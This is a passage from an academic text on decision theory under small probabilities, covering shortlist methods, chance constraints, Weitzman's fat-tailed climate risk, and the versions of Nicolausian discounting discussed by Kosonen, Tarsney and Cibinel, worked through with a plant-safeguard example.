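In *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice* (2007), the economists Manzini and Mariotti studied a procedure of this kind, which they call a rational shortlist method. The decision-maker applies two criteria, always in the same order. An option is eliminated if another available option beats it on the first criterion, and the second criterion selects one of those left. In one of their examples, a cautious investor first eliminates portfolios that are too risky relative to the others available, then ranks the rest by expected return. The relative risk test followed by expected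 utility has the same form.

A rational shortlist method can lead to choices that go round in a circle. Suppose Z's probability of catastrophe is $10^{-7}$ instead of $10^{-8}$. X is then 50 times as risky as Z, but Y is only 8 times as risky. The company would make these choices:

- Between X and Y, both pass, and it picks X for its higher expected utility.
- Between Y and Z, both pass, and it picks Y.
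- Between X and Z, the test removes X, and it picks Z.
- Among all three, the test removes X, and it picks Y over Z.

So the company picks X when only X and Y are on offer, but picks Y when Z is also available, even though it does not want Z. This violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, under which someone who chooses one option when a second is available never chooses the second when the first is available.

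Manzini and Mariotti think an entirely reasonable way of deciding can produce such a violation. In their example, an arbitrator first discards any allocation if another would make someone better off and no one worse off, then picks the fairest of the rest. The arbitrator's choices can form the same circle. People's actual choices are often circular too. In an experiment Manzini and Mariotti cite, 64 per cent of subjects made circular choices at least once with only three alternatives.

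Shortlist methods do not permit every pattern of choice. Manzini and Mariotti proved that a person's choices are consistent with such a method if and only if they meet two conditions. First, an option the person chooses from each of two menus must also be their choice when the menus are combined. Second, if they choose steak when the only alternative is fish, and again when a long list of pizzas is added, they must not choose fish when only some of those pizzas are added. One consequence is that an option chosen over each rival in a pairwise choice is also chosen when all the rivals are present. This holds for any number of criteria applied in a fixed order.

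A fixed threshold avoids circular rankings. If a company ranks every option that passes above every option that fails, and uses expected utility within each group, it has one ranking for every menu. The circular ranking of X, Y and Z therefore comes from the relative standard, which a company doesn't need in order to screen its options.

### Chance constraints and safety-first rules

Investors and planners have long used option screens with fixed thresholds, under the name of chance constraints. Charnes and Cooper (1959), in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, introduced them for planning under uncertainty, with a typical industrial problem as their illustration. A chance constraint allows a plan to miss a requirement, but only with a probability up to a stated limit. Arzac (1974), in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, analysed the version for investors:

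$$\max\; E(W) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr(W < s) \le \alpha$$

Here *W* is the investor's final wealth, *s* is the level below which the investor is ruined, and α is the highest acceptable probability of ruin. With utility in place of wealth, the precautionary screen is the special case in which α is zero and *s* is the constant *c*. Whether a portfolio passes doesn't depend on the other portfolios, so the investor gets the same result by screening before or after ranking.

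Arzac nevertheless concluded that an investor who accepts expected utility theory should not use a fixed α. If α is fixed, no gain in expected wealth can compensate for exceeding the risk limit even slightly, which violates the theory's continuity and independence axioms.

The plant example can also reproduce the conflict with independence. Suppose the company accepts a probability of at most one in a million of losing more than a million. Option D yields 100 but has a two-in-a-million chance of a loss of two million, so it is worth about 96. D fails the test, so the company picks B, worth 90. A coin toss between D and B has a one-in-a-million chance of the loss, so it passes the test, and it ranks above B because it is worth about 93. The company therefore prefers B to D but prefers a coin toss between them to having B for certain, which violates the independence axiom.

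A limit can also be so low that nothing passes. In an example of Arzac's, an investor divides money between two risky assets, and the best available mix depends on α as follows:

| Highest acceptable probability of ruin (α) | Actual probability of ruin | Expected wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.35 | No mix passes | – |
| 0.35 to just under 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| 0.55 to just under 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.97 |
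| 0.75 or more | 0.75 | 1.12 |

Another defect of the mix with a probability of ruin of 0.55 is that no fixed penalty for ruin makes it the best choice, although an investor who limits that probability to 0.6 would end up with it. Moving to it from the safest mix adds 0.20 to the probability of ruin and 0.08 to expected wealth. Moving from it to the riskiest mix adds another 0.20 to the probability of ruin but 0.15 to expected wealth, so anyone who thinks the first move is worth the risk should make the second as well.

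Arzac's alternative is for the investor to subtract a penalty *k* whenever wealth falls below the ruin level *s*, and so maximise $E(W) - k\Pr(W<s)$. A small increase in the probability of ruin then lowers this total only slightly, and a higher return can offset it. Arzac also found that the defect of the middle mix cannot arise when returns follow a joint normal distribution and the assets' average returns lie above the ruin level. Extreme losses are very rare under a normal distribution, so this result offers little reassurance about catastrophes.

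The economist A. D. Roy proposed the safety-first rule in 1952. *Roy's Safety‐First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events* (Chiu, Wong and Li, 2012) explains that an investor following the rule minimises the probability of disaster, subject to a budget and a minimum level of expected final wealth. The rule screens portfolios by expected value and ranks them by probability of disaster, which reverses the roles of risk and return.

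If a disaster at the plant is any loss above a million, B and C tie under this rule, because neither carries any chance of one. Yet B is better than C by 90 whether or not the hazard is present. Jansen et al. (2000) mention this weakness in their account of the rule's history, where they note that the original criterion fails to rank some risky assets whose order is unambiguous.

The choice among X, Y and Z, with Z's risk back at $10^{-8}$, shows how far these procedures can diverge:

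| Procedure | Choice |
|---|---|
| Expected utility alone | X |
| Relative test on all three, then expected utility | Z |
| Shortlist of the best two, relative test, then expected utility | X |
| Probability of catastrophe at most one in a million, then expected utility | Y |
| Safety-first, with an expected utility of at least 1 | Z |
| Safety-first, with an expected utility of at least 5 | Y |

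### When deleting a state is harmless

A state screen leaves every option on the list, so the company never runs out of options. But the ranking the company computes may differ from the true one. A simple bound gives the conditions under which the two rankings must match.

Take two acts, *a* and *b*, and divide the states into a set *K* that the company keeps and a set *D* that it deletes. The difference between the acts' expected utilities is

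$$EU(a)-EU(b)=\sum_{s \in K}p(s)\,[u(a,s)-u(b,s)]+\sum_{s \in D}p(s)\,[u(a,s)-u(b,s)].$$

Call the first sum Δ, the lead of *a* over *b* in the states that the company keeps. Let *q* be the total probability of the deleted states, and suppose that the two acts' utilities never differ by more than *R* in any of them. The second sum then lies between $-qR$ and $qR$. If

$$\Delta > qR,$$

the deleted states cannot overturn the lead, and *a* is better than *b* with or without them. (The rescaling under the de minimis rule does not change which act leads.)

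With the hazard back at its original probability of $10^{-7}$, the plant's three comparisons come out as follows:

| Comparison | Lead without the hazard | $qR$ | Effect of deleting the hazard | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 10 | About 1,000 | Reverses the ranking | About $10^{-9}$ |
| A over C | 100 | About 1,000 | Reverses the ranking | About $10^{-8}$ |
| B over C | 90 | 0.000009 | None | None, since B is always better |

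The break-even probability is the point at which the two acts have the same expected utility. For A and B it satisfies

$$10(1-p) = p\,(10^{10}+90), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx 10^{-9}.$$

It is generally close to Δ/*R* when a single rare state favours the other act. At a hazard probability of $10^{-10}$, $qR$ is only 1, so ignoring the hazard does not change the company's choice.

*R* measures the difference between two acts, not the size of the disaster. If an earthquake would cause the same loss whatever the company did, *R* would be zero for that state, and the company could ignore it at any probability. The leading act can still be better when its lead is smaller than $qR$, for instance if the deleted states also favour it. If the company does choose wrongly, it gives up at most $qR - \Delta$, which is about 990 for A and B.

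Because *q* is the total probability of everything the company deletes, a threshold on single states gives no protection by itself. If it deletes *n* states, each with a probability below *t*, then *q* can be almost as large as *nt*. To be sure of the ranking, the company needs

$$t \le \frac{\Delta}{nR}.$$

The five valve failures from the previous section each had a probability below the cut-off of one in a million, yet their combined $qR$ was about 20,000.

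A harmless threshold must therefore shrink as the stakes grow. In the choice between A and B, a threshold of one in a million is harmless for losses up to about ten million. The threshold must fall to about one in a billion for a loss of ten billion, and to about one in a trillion for a loss of ten trillion. It must also shrink as the lead gets smaller. If two acts tie over the states that the company keeps, no positive *q* passes the test unless *R* is zero, so a tiny probability can break the tie.

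The cut-off can still save a company some work, even though applying it requires some knowledge of *R*. The company needs only upper limits for *q* and *R*, which are often much easier to find than an estimate of every rare accident. If an insurer can establish that no accident at a site would cost more than fifty million, it can set aside many unlikely accidents without modelling them.

Adler thinks an ideally rational decision-maker has no use even for a cut-off that closely approximates the full calculation. He allows that some cut-offs may be justified for real officials, who have limited time, but he sees no good method for telling which. The inequality helps by identifying cut-offs that cannot change a particular choice. It does not settle how much accuracy an official should give up to save time when a cut-off might change the choice.

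### Unlimited losses and fat tails

The bound requires a finite *R*. If the possible losses have no upper limit, no such *R* exists, and the company has to look at how quickly the probabilities fall as the losses rise.

Suppose that the accident with a loss of ten billion and a probability of $10^{-10}$ is only the mildest in an endless series. If each later accident is ten times as bad as the one before and a hundred times less likely, the series lowers A's value by 1, then 0.1, then 0.01 and so on. The total is about 1.1, so A stays near 98.9 and beats B. The accidents after the mildest lower A's value by only about 0.11 altogether, so the company can safely ignore them.

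If each successive accident is ten times as bad as the last but only a tenth as likely, each one lowers A's value by another 1. A starts 10 ahead of B. Ten accidents cancel this lead, and the eleventh, a loss of $10^{20}$ with a probability of $10^{-20}$, puts B ahead by 1. A company with a cut-off at $10^{-15}$ would choose A, and one with a cut-off at $10^{-25}$ would choose B. However far a company lowers its cut-off, A's value keeps falling, because there is always another accident to count.

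Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that climate policy faces a problem of this second kind. He distinguished thin-tailed probability distributions, such as the normal distribution, from fat-tailed ones, such as power laws, in which the probability of extreme values approaches zero more slowly than exponentially. If the tails are known to be thin, an analyst can in principle state where to cut the distribution off and still get an accurate approximation. Weitzman found that this is not guaranteed in general for fat tails.

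His model has only two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. The quantity he studied is the amount of present consumption that people would give up for one extra guaranteed unit in the future:

$$E[M] = \beta\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-\eta y} f(y)\,dy$$

Here *y* is the growth of consumption (the logarithm of future consumption relative to today's), *f* is its probability density, β is the weight on the future and η measures aversion to risk. In a catastrophe *y* is very negative, and the term $e^{-\eta y}$ becomes enormous, since an extra unit of consumption is worth most to people who have almost nothing. The integral is finite if *f* falls fast enough to offset this, as a normal distribution does, but it is infinite if *f* follows a power law.

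In Weitzman's model, fat tails arise from ordinary ignorance about how much growth varies. Suppose growth follows a normal distribution with an unknown spread. An analyst who estimates the spread from a finite number of observations has to average over many possible spreads, including some very large ones. This gives a Student *t*-distribution, which nearly matches the normal distribution in the middle but has power-law tails. More data make the tails thinner, but no finite amount makes them thin in Weitzman's sense, because catastrophes are too rare to be observed often.

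Uncertainty about a probability has a milder effect of the same kind at the plant. Suppose the company is 99 per cent confident in a model that puts the probability of the hazard at $10^{-10}$, and 1 per cent confident in one that puts it at $10^{-6}$. The weighted average is about $10^{-8}$, ten times the break-even probability for A and B, and nearly all of it comes from the model the company thinks is probably wrong. The company would choose B if it used both models, but A if it relied only on the one it prefers.

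To avoid an infinite result, Weitzman assumed a floor below which consumption cannot fall. He tied it to a parameter resembling the value of a statistical life (the rate at which people trade consumption against a small risk of death), but for civilisation as a whole. If the parameter is 100 times annual consumption, roughly the figure for one person, the floor is about 1 per cent of today's consumption; if it is 1,000 times, the floor is about 0.1 per cent. Under his "dismal theorem", $E[M]$ grows without limit as this parameter does.

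The floor makes the answer finite, but the answer depends on where the analyst sets the floor. Weitzman thought the same problem would arise with any other device, such as capping the utility function or truncating the probabilities. Enough evidence makes the extreme cases negligible for any given floor, but however much evidence there is, a low enough floor makes them dominate again. Similarly, for the plant, every size of loss had a harmless threshold, but no single threshold was harmless for all sizes.

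Cut-offs of this sort occur in climate science. Weitzman drew on 22 studies of how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled, which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had compiled in 2007. One of the panel's comparisons set the probability of warming above 10°C to zero in every curve, even where the original study had not. After adding the effect of gases released from thawing soils, Weitzman put the chance of eventual warming above 10°C at about 5 per cent and above 20°C at about 1 per cent, though he called these figures wildly uncertain. Both are thousands of times higher than a regulator's one in a million, so a de minimis rule at that level would not have removed them, but the theorem concerns even more extreme outcomes.

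Weitzman argued against the usual practice of setting such guesses aside until better evidence arrives, because other things being equal, vaguer knowledge of the tail makes it fatter and gives it more weight in the calculation. His model probably overstates the case somewhat, since its two periods leave little room for people to learn and change course. Another economist, William Nordhaus, raised this point as part of his objection. According to Rendall (2017) in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, Nordhaus held that a catastrophe would require an improbably sensitive climate, improbably high damages, and scientists and governments who remained improbably complacent as the warning signs appeared. This argument supports a smaller probability but does not supply the upper limit on the loss that the cut-off also needs.

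A literally infinite loss would not help advocates of strong action either. Rendall points out that deep cuts in emissions might also, through an unlikely chain of events, end in catastrophe, for instance by causing a depression that leads to militarist governments and nuclear war. If that loss too were infinite, both policies would have an infinite expected loss, and expected utility could not rank them. He reads Weitzman as claiming only that the loss could be enormous. If the loss is finite, the ranking depends on the probabilities again, and it favours cuts because high emissions are much more likely to lead to permanent ruin.

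## What is ignored: outcomes, states or tails of the distribution

The advice to ignore small probabilities doesn't specify what they are probabilities of. The company at the plant could ignore improbable outcomes, improbable states of the world, or the extreme ends of an option's range of results. With the plant's original figures and a cut-off of one in a million, every version favours A (run as it is), because the hazard is an improbable outcome, an improbable state and an extreme result. In other cases the versions disagree, and several of them rank a plainly worse option above a better one.

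Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, worked out the main versions and found a fault in each. One of her examples separates most of them. A machine draws a whole number from 1 to 100, and a person can have either a red ticket or a blue one, with these payoffs in utility:

| Number drawn | 1–49 | 50 | 51 | 52–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Red ticket | 10 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
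| Blue ticket | 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The expected utility is 6 for the red ticket and 6.9 for the blue one. The choice doesn't require this calculation, since the blue ticket pays 90 more if the number is 50 and the same otherwise. The threshold is 0.03, which is far too high for practical use but keeps the arithmetic simple.

### Ignoring improbable outcomes

Under naive discounting, the simplest version, the decision-maker drops every outcome of an option whose total probability is below the threshold, rescales the other probabilities so that they add up to one, and calculates expected utility as usual. The payoff of 100 has a probability of 0.01 with the red ticket and 0.02 with the blue one, so it drops out of both. The tickets are then worth

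$$\text{red: } \frac{0.50}{0.99}\times 10 \approx 5.05, \qquad \text{blue: } \frac{0.49}{0.98}\times 10 = 5.$$

Naive discounting therefore favours the red ticket. This violates statewise dominance, the principle that people should prefer one act to another if the first is at least as good in every state and better in some possible state.

Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, gave a more realistic violation. A risk analyst has to rank paints for a playground by their effects on health. Two of the paints are identical except that one of them causes cancer in children with a very rare genetic condition. The matrix has three states, filled in here with illustrative numbers:

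| | No reaction | Mild rash | Child with the rare condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.9 | Just under 0.1 | $10^{-7}$ |
| First paint | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Second paint | 0 | −1 | −1,000,000 |

With a cut-off of one in a million, the analyst ignores the last column and values both paints at −0.1, so she has no reason to avoid the carcinogenic paint, even if the other one costs no more. Likewise, if the safeguard at the plant were free, so that B yielded 100 in both states, the de minimis rule would rank A and B equally.

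Monton, who defends Nicolausian discounting, replies that such violations should not count against it, because expected utility theory has them too. If a possible state has a probability of exactly zero, an improvement in that state adds nothing to an act's expected utility. Kosonen agrees that expected utility theory has these violations. But they arise only when the improvement is confined to states with zero probability. The rare condition at the playground has a positive probability, so a full calculation ranks the safer paint first.

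Naive discounting also depends on how finely the decision-maker describes the outcomes. If every ticket in the earlier ten-million-ticket lottery wins a prize equal to its number, a random ticket is worth about five million on average. But the probability of winning any particular prize is below the cut-off, so the rule again deletes every outcome and gives the lottery no value.

Kosonen considers two remedies. One is to count outcomes as different only if the decision-maker prefers one to the other. This would pool the five valve failures from the earlier example if their losses were exactly equal, but it does not help with the lottery, where everyone prefers a larger prize. The other remedy is to lower the threshold until at least one outcome is no longer ignored. This works for the lottery but fails for a dart thrown at a board on which every point pays a different amount, because each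 point has probability zero.

Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, mentions two more refined rules, which he thinks are still too sensitive to small differences between outcomes:

- The first rule ignores outcomes that are at least *n* times less probable than the most probable one. Let *n* be a million, and suppose a coin toss pays nothing on heads and a ticket in the lottery above on tails. Each prize is now ten million times less probable than heads, so the rule ignores them all and values an even chance of about five million at nothing.
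- The second rule ignores the least probable outcomes up to a total probability of *t*. Suppose A's yield at the plant varies slightly with the weather, so that instead of a single yield of 100 there are a billion different yields close to 100, each with a probability of about one in a billion. With *t* at one in a million, the rule deletes a thousand of these ordinary yields and keeps the hazard, which is a hundred times more probable than any of them. The company therefore installs the safeguard. If its accountant rounded the yields to the nearest whole number, the rule would delete the hazard and the company would run the plant unprotected.

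### Small probabilities as tie-breakers

The analyst at the playground only needs to break a tie, which she can do with lexical discounting. This rule ranks options by their discounted expected utility and, if two tie, compares their full expected utilities. Both paints come to −0.1 after discounting, and the full calculation favours the safer one.

Red still leads by 5.05 to 5, however, so there is no tie for the full expected utilities to break, and lexical discounting also selects the worse ticket. The trouble is in the rescaling, because dropping the payoff of 100 removes only the number 51 from the red ticket but both 50 and 51 from the blue one. Red is therefore still credited with its payoff of 10 on the number 50, even though blue's payoff of 100 on the same number has been dropped.

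The analyst could instead remove every dominated option first and discount afterwards. The order is essential, because if she discounted first, the two paints would look identical and the dominance test would remove neither. Kosonen finds this approach ad hoc, though she allows that some may think the better fit with intuition is worth the loss of simplicity.

Another defect of this procedure is that choices between pairs form a cycle when a third option pays 5.02 for certain. The sure payment neither dominates nor is dominated by either ticket, so they are compared by discounted value. The red ticket (5.05) beats the sure payment, which beats the blue ticket (5). But blue beats red because the dominance test removes red. Manzini and Mariotti's shortlist methods also allow such cycles.

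### Ignoring improbable states

State discounting removes the same states from every option the decision-maker compares. The numbers 50 and 51 each have a probability of 0.01, so she ignores both, and each ticket is then worth 5. She breaks the tie in favour of the blue ticket, which has the higher full expected utility.

As with outcomes, the verdict depends on how the agent divides up the states. Kosonen suggests treating two situations as the same state if each option's outcome is equally good in both. The division then depends on which options the agent compares, and there are three ways to choose them.

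Pairwise state discounting divides the states separately for each pair of options. Kosonen uses a set of lotteries to show that this can produce a cycle, and the same result can arise in the plant example. Suppose that each of two valves has a probability of $6 \times 10^{-7}$ of failing, and that they never fail together. The company can run the plant as it is (A), with the full safeguard (B), or with a cheaper half-safeguard (H) that protects only against the first valve failing.

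| | No failure | First valve fails | Second valve fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: run as it is | 100 | $-10^{10}$ | $-10^{10}$ |
| B: full safeguard | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| H: half-safeguard | 95 | 95 | $-10^{10}$ |

By expected utility, B is far ahead of both. With a cut-off of one in a million, the pairwise comparisons are as follows:

- Between A and B, it makes no difference which valve fails. The company treats the failures as one state with a probability of 1.2 in a million, keeps it, and prefers B.
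- Between B and H, only the second valve matters. Its failure is below the cut-off, so the company ignores it and prefers H, by 95 to 90.
- Between H and A, the two failures are different states, because H yields 95 in one and a catastrophe in the other. Both are below the cut-off, so the company ignores them and prefers A, by 100 to 95.

The company prefers B to A, A to H and H to B, so it has no best option. A lower threshold would not prevent this, because whatever the threshold, two failures can each have a probability just below it and a combined probability above it.

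Set-dependent state discounting divides the states once for all the options on offer, so the company can rank A, B and H together. When the half-safeguard H is available, the company must treat the two valve failures as separate states. It ignores both and chooses A. Without H, it would treat the failures as one state, keep that state, and choose the full safeguard, B. Adding an option the company does not want therefore changes its choice from B to A. This violates contraction consistency, the principle that an option worth choosing from a long list is still worth choosing from a shorter list that contains it.

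Both versions can also lead a decision-maker to choose the option with worse odds. Suppose two separate coins replace the number machine. The red ticket now pays 10 if the first coin lands on heads (0.5), nothing on tails (0.49) and 100 on its edge (0.01). The blue ticket makes the same payments on the second coin, with probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Every state in which either coin lands on its edge has a probability below 0.03, so the decision-maker ignores it. In the remaining states, heads has a probability of about 0.505 for the first coin and 0.5 for the second, so red has the higher expected payoff, at about 5.05 to blue's 5. Yet both tickets offer a 0.51 chance of at least 10, and blue offers the greater chance of 100. Blue therefore stochastically dominates red, meaning that its chance of paying at least a given amount is never lower than red's and is higher for some amounts.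 With the number machine, state discounting selected blue for the same payoffs and probabilities.

Baseline state discounting compares each option only with the status quo, here the certainty of getting nothing, so adding or removing other options does not change an option's value. But in the number machine example, it has the same defect as lexical discounting. For the red ticket, the number 50 is grouped with 1 to 49, which all pay 10, so the decision-maker keeps it. For the blue ticket, 50 is grouped with 51, so she ignores it. Red again has the higher value, 5.05 to 5, although blue dominates it.

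### Capping the extremes

So far, ignoring an outcome has meant deleting it and rescaling the rest. Stochastic discounting instead counts an extreme outcome as if it were a less extreme one. The decision-maker builds up the value of an option's gains level by level, and stops when the chance of reaching the next level is below the threshold:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Pr(u \ge u_i)\,(u_i - u_{i-1})$$

Here $u_1, u_2, \dots$ are the possible gains in rising order, $u_0$ is zero, and $u_m$ is the highest gain for which the probability of gaining that much or more is at least some threshold. She treats losses the same way and adds the two results.

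Each ticket gives a 0.51 chance of at least 10, which contributes 5.1. Both tickets have a chance of 100 below 0.03, so she stops there and counts the 100 as 10. The tickets tie at 5.1, and the full calculation selects blue. Because the method uses only the chance of reaching each level, it gives the same answer for the coins.

It does need a zero point that separates gains from losses. One version, which Kosonen calls absolutist, uses an objective neutral level of utility. Suppose the company at the original plant already has 20 billion units of utility in reserve. It is then certain to end up with at least about 10 billion, even after the catastrophe. The catastrophe is therefore not a negative outcome, and the company does not ignore it. A is worth about 900 less than the reserve and B is worth 90 more, so the company chooses B and installs the safeguard. With no reserve, it would ignore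 the catastrophe and choose A. If past value counts too, someone who discovers that the past was better than historians thought may have to reconsider which risks to ignore today.

A baseline version instead measures gains and losses from the status quo, so the reserve makes no difference. Kosonen thinks this version better captures the purpose of discounting, though she notes that it must sometimes violate stochastic dominance.

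Pruss (2022) proposed a similar rule that needs no zero point. He sets an upper and a lower limit on utility, based on a probability threshold that he admits is mysterious. Values above the upper limit count as the upper limit, and values below the lower limit count as the lower. He points out that this suits utility scales, which often have no fixed zero or unit.

### Trimming the tails

Tail discounting also needs no zero point. The decision-maker orders an option's outcomes from worst to best, removes a probability of *t* from each end, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. If two options tie, she compares their full expected utilities. With *t* = 0.03, she removes 0.03 of the zeros from the bottom of both tickets. From the top, she removes the single 100 and 0.02 of the tens for the red ticket, and both 100s and 0.01 of the tens for the blue ticket. Each ticket is left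 with a probability of 0.48 out of 0.94 of paying 10, so they tie at about 5.11. She then compares their full expected utilities and chooses blue.

Tail discounting also works for the lottery in which every prize is improbable. With a threshold of one in a million, it removes only the ten smallest and ten largest prizes, so a ticket is still worth about five million.

The five valve failures have a combined probability of two in a million. Tail discounting trims the worst one in a million and keeps the other one in a million, so A is worth about −9,900. Stochastic discounting, with an idle plant as the baseline, keeps the full two in a million and at most caps the size of the worst losses, so A is worth about −19,900. The company installs the safeguard under both methods, even if the five losses differ by a unit or two. Neither method needs the special rule for grouping similar losses that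 the de minimis rule needed.

Kosonen's objection to both methods is that they violate the independence axiom, by which a shared part of two options should not affect the choice between them. In her example, the two options differ only in the first two columns:

| Probability | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious option | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reckless option | −1,000,000 | 1 | 1 |

At a threshold of 0.01, tail discounting removes the loss of a million from the reckless option, which is then worth exactly 1. The cautious option keeps half of its probability of yielding 0 and is worth about 0.99, so the decision-maker prefers the reckless option, however large the loss. But if the last column, where the options are the same, were removed, she would prefer nothing to an even chance of gaining 1 or losing a million. Stochastic discounting gives the same two verdicts at a threshold of 0.02.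 Such preferences expose her to a money pump, a series of trades that leaves her worse off for certain.

### Which versions need the full list of options

The versions also differ in how much the decision-maker must know about the other options before she can discount a given option. This determines whether it matters if she removes options before or after discounting.

| Version | Choice with the number machine | What she needs besides the option itself |
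|---|---|---|
| Naive | Red | Nothing |
| Lexical | Red | Nothing |
| State, pairwise | Blue | The option she compares it with |
| State, set-dependent | Blue | Every option on the list |
| State, baseline | Red | The status quo |
| Stochastic, absolutist | Blue | A neutral level of utility |
| Stochastic, baseline | Blue | The status quo |
| Tail | Blue | Nothing |

Suppose two companies use set-dependent discounting, and a regulator forbids the half-safeguard H, which neither company wanted. Whether a company installs the full safeguard then depends on when it removes H from its list of options. A company that removes H before discounting compares only A and B, keeps the combined valve failure in its calculation, and installs the full safeguard. A company that discounts while H is still on the list deletes both failures, so it runs the plant unprotected after removing H.

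The procedure that removes dominated options first also depends on the full list of options, because it removes the red ticket only if the blue ticket is there to dominate it. If an option screen removed the blue ticket before the dominance test, red would survive and beat the sure payment of 5.02. If the dominance test came first, it would remove red, the screen would then remove blue, and only the sure payment would be left.

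With tail discounting, an option's value does not depend on the other options on the list. An option screen with a fixed standard can therefore come before or after the ranking, as under plain expected utility, if both steps use the original probabilities. If the company applied the precautionary screen only to what was left after trimming, the screen would remove no options, just as it removes none after the de minimis rule.

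### Cibinel's dilemma

Tail discounting is the strongest of these versions, but it may fail at the task for which philosophers wanted discounting in the first place, which is to avoid fanaticism. Fanaticism is the view that any probability of a good outcome, however tiny, outweighs a certain modest good if the outcome is valuable enough. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that no version can avoid it at an acceptable price. The argument runs as follows:

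1. Expected utility theory is fanatical if utilities have no upper limit, and Nicolausian discounting is supposed to cure this by ignoring outcomes with small enough probabilities.
2. Some lotteries contain only outcomes with small probabilities, and intuitively a decision-maker should ignore none of them.
3. The discounter therefore needs a procedure to separate the small probabilities that she should ignore from those that she should count.
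4. Any such procedure either delivers fanatical verdicts as bad as those of expected utility theory or leads to cyclic preferences.

The lottery with ten million different prizes supports the second premise, and the third follows from it. The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which Tarsney offers a way to derive. He sees his own argument as unifying points made by Cibinel and Kosonen.

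Tarsney observes that small probabilities are rarer in practice than small differences in probability. A voter's candidate, for example, usually has a fair chance of winning without that vote, which raises the chance only slightly. Tarsney thinks that anyone who objects to giving up a sure good for a tiny chance of an enormous one should also object to giving it up for a tiny increase in a chance that is already substantial. Such a person holds that, for some improvement and some small probability, getting the improvement for certain is always better than shifting that much probability from a bad outcome to a good one, however far apart the two outcomes are.

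To see where this leads, take four equally probable states, and suppose the decision-maker counts a probability of ¼ as small. (With a million states, the same construction works for one in a million.)

| Plan | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Expected utility | After trimming ¼ from each end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4.75 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
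| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 4.25 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each plan is better than the one before it by 1 in three of the states and worse by 4 in the other. Someone who never gives up any payoff for a small shift in probability prefers plan 1 to plan 0, plan 2 to plan 1, and so on up to plan 4. But plan 0 gives 5 for certain and plan 4 gives 4 for certain, so she must also prefer plan 0 to plan 4, which makes her preferences cyclic.

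The proof assumes only that any outcome can be improved and that a certain better outcome is preferable to a certain worse one. It does not depend on the size of the numbers in the table, which could be ranks. Tarsney concludes that anyone who accepts these two assumptions and rejects cycles cannot always prefer the certain improvement. To show that she must sometimes give up the certain improvement for a small shift in probability, he needs two more contentious assumptions. These are that she can rank every pair of options and that her rankings are transitive, meaning that if she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, she ranks A at least as high as C.

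Tail discounting meets both of these conditions and, as the last column shows, avoids the cycle by making such a shift. The decision-maker ignores the first bad state and so prefers plan 1 to plan 0. Plan 2 has a second bad state, and only one of the two fits into the trimmed tail. The other counts in full, so the decision-maker stays with plan 1.

In the plant example, suppose again that a danger next door brings the same catastrophe with a probability of one in ten thousand, whatever the company does. Tail discounting at one in a million removes only a hundredth of that probability, so the calculation already includes catastrophe for both A and B. The extra one in ten million from the company's own hazard now counts at full weight, and B leads by about 990, just as it does under expected utility. If the loss were ten trillion, the company would pay up to about a million for the safeguard.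 The amount it would pay grows without limit as the loss grows, even though its own hazard is well below the cut-off and it would not pay even 10 without the danger next door.

Other versions lead to cyclic preferences. Tarsney describes one, quantile discounting, that is designed to resist small shifts in probability everywhere. The decision-maker orders each option's results from worst to best and compares the two options position by position. If one option is better over only a small enough share of the positions, she ignores its advantage there, however large it is. Plan 2's results in order are 2, 2, 7, 7, and plan 1's are 1, 6, 6, 6. Plan 1 is better only in the second quarter, so she ignores that advantage and prefers plan 2. The same holds at every other step, so her preferences form a cycle.

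### What a defender of tail discounting can answer

A defender can reply that tail discounting was never meant to ignore small differences in probability. It still rejects the bargains that made people object to expected utility, such as giving up a good life for a minute chance of a fabulous one and near-certain death otherwise. When a catastrophe is already fairly likely, making it slightly more likely is an ordinary harm, and it is not obviously fanatical to give something up to avoid it. This reply has some force, because the intuition against fanaticism is clearest in choices between a certainty and a long shot. It is less convincing at the plant, where tail discounting makes the company's decision to protect against its own hazard depend on an independent danger next door.

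She can also point out that Tarsney's proof covers the usual alternative too, which is to keep expected utility but put upper and lower bounds on the utilities. That theory ranks every pair of options, and its ranking is transitive, so under the same assumptions it must sometimes give up a great deal for a small shift in probability. If the first horn of the dilemma is a reason to reject tail discounting, it is also a reason to reject bounded utility.

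One can also trim the differences between options instead of their final results. Kosonen describes a version that measures every option against a baseline. At the plant, this removes the influence of the danger next door, because the difference between running with and without the safeguard is catastrophic only with a probability of one in ten million. In the table of plans, the result depends on whether the baseline moves. If it stays at plan 0, the differences for plan 2 are −3, −3, 2 and 2. Their average after trimming is −0.5, compared with 1 for plan 1, so the decision-maker stops at plan 1 as before. If the baseline moves to whatever plan she currently has, every step counts as a gain of 1 after trimming, and she goes round the cycle.

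Cibinel also rejects a threshold that varies with the context, arguing that it brings back either fanatical verdicts or cycles. The table suggests why. If the decision-maker widens the lower tail at each step to include the newest bad state, she keeps moving towards plan 4. If she stops widening it, the next bad state counts in full.

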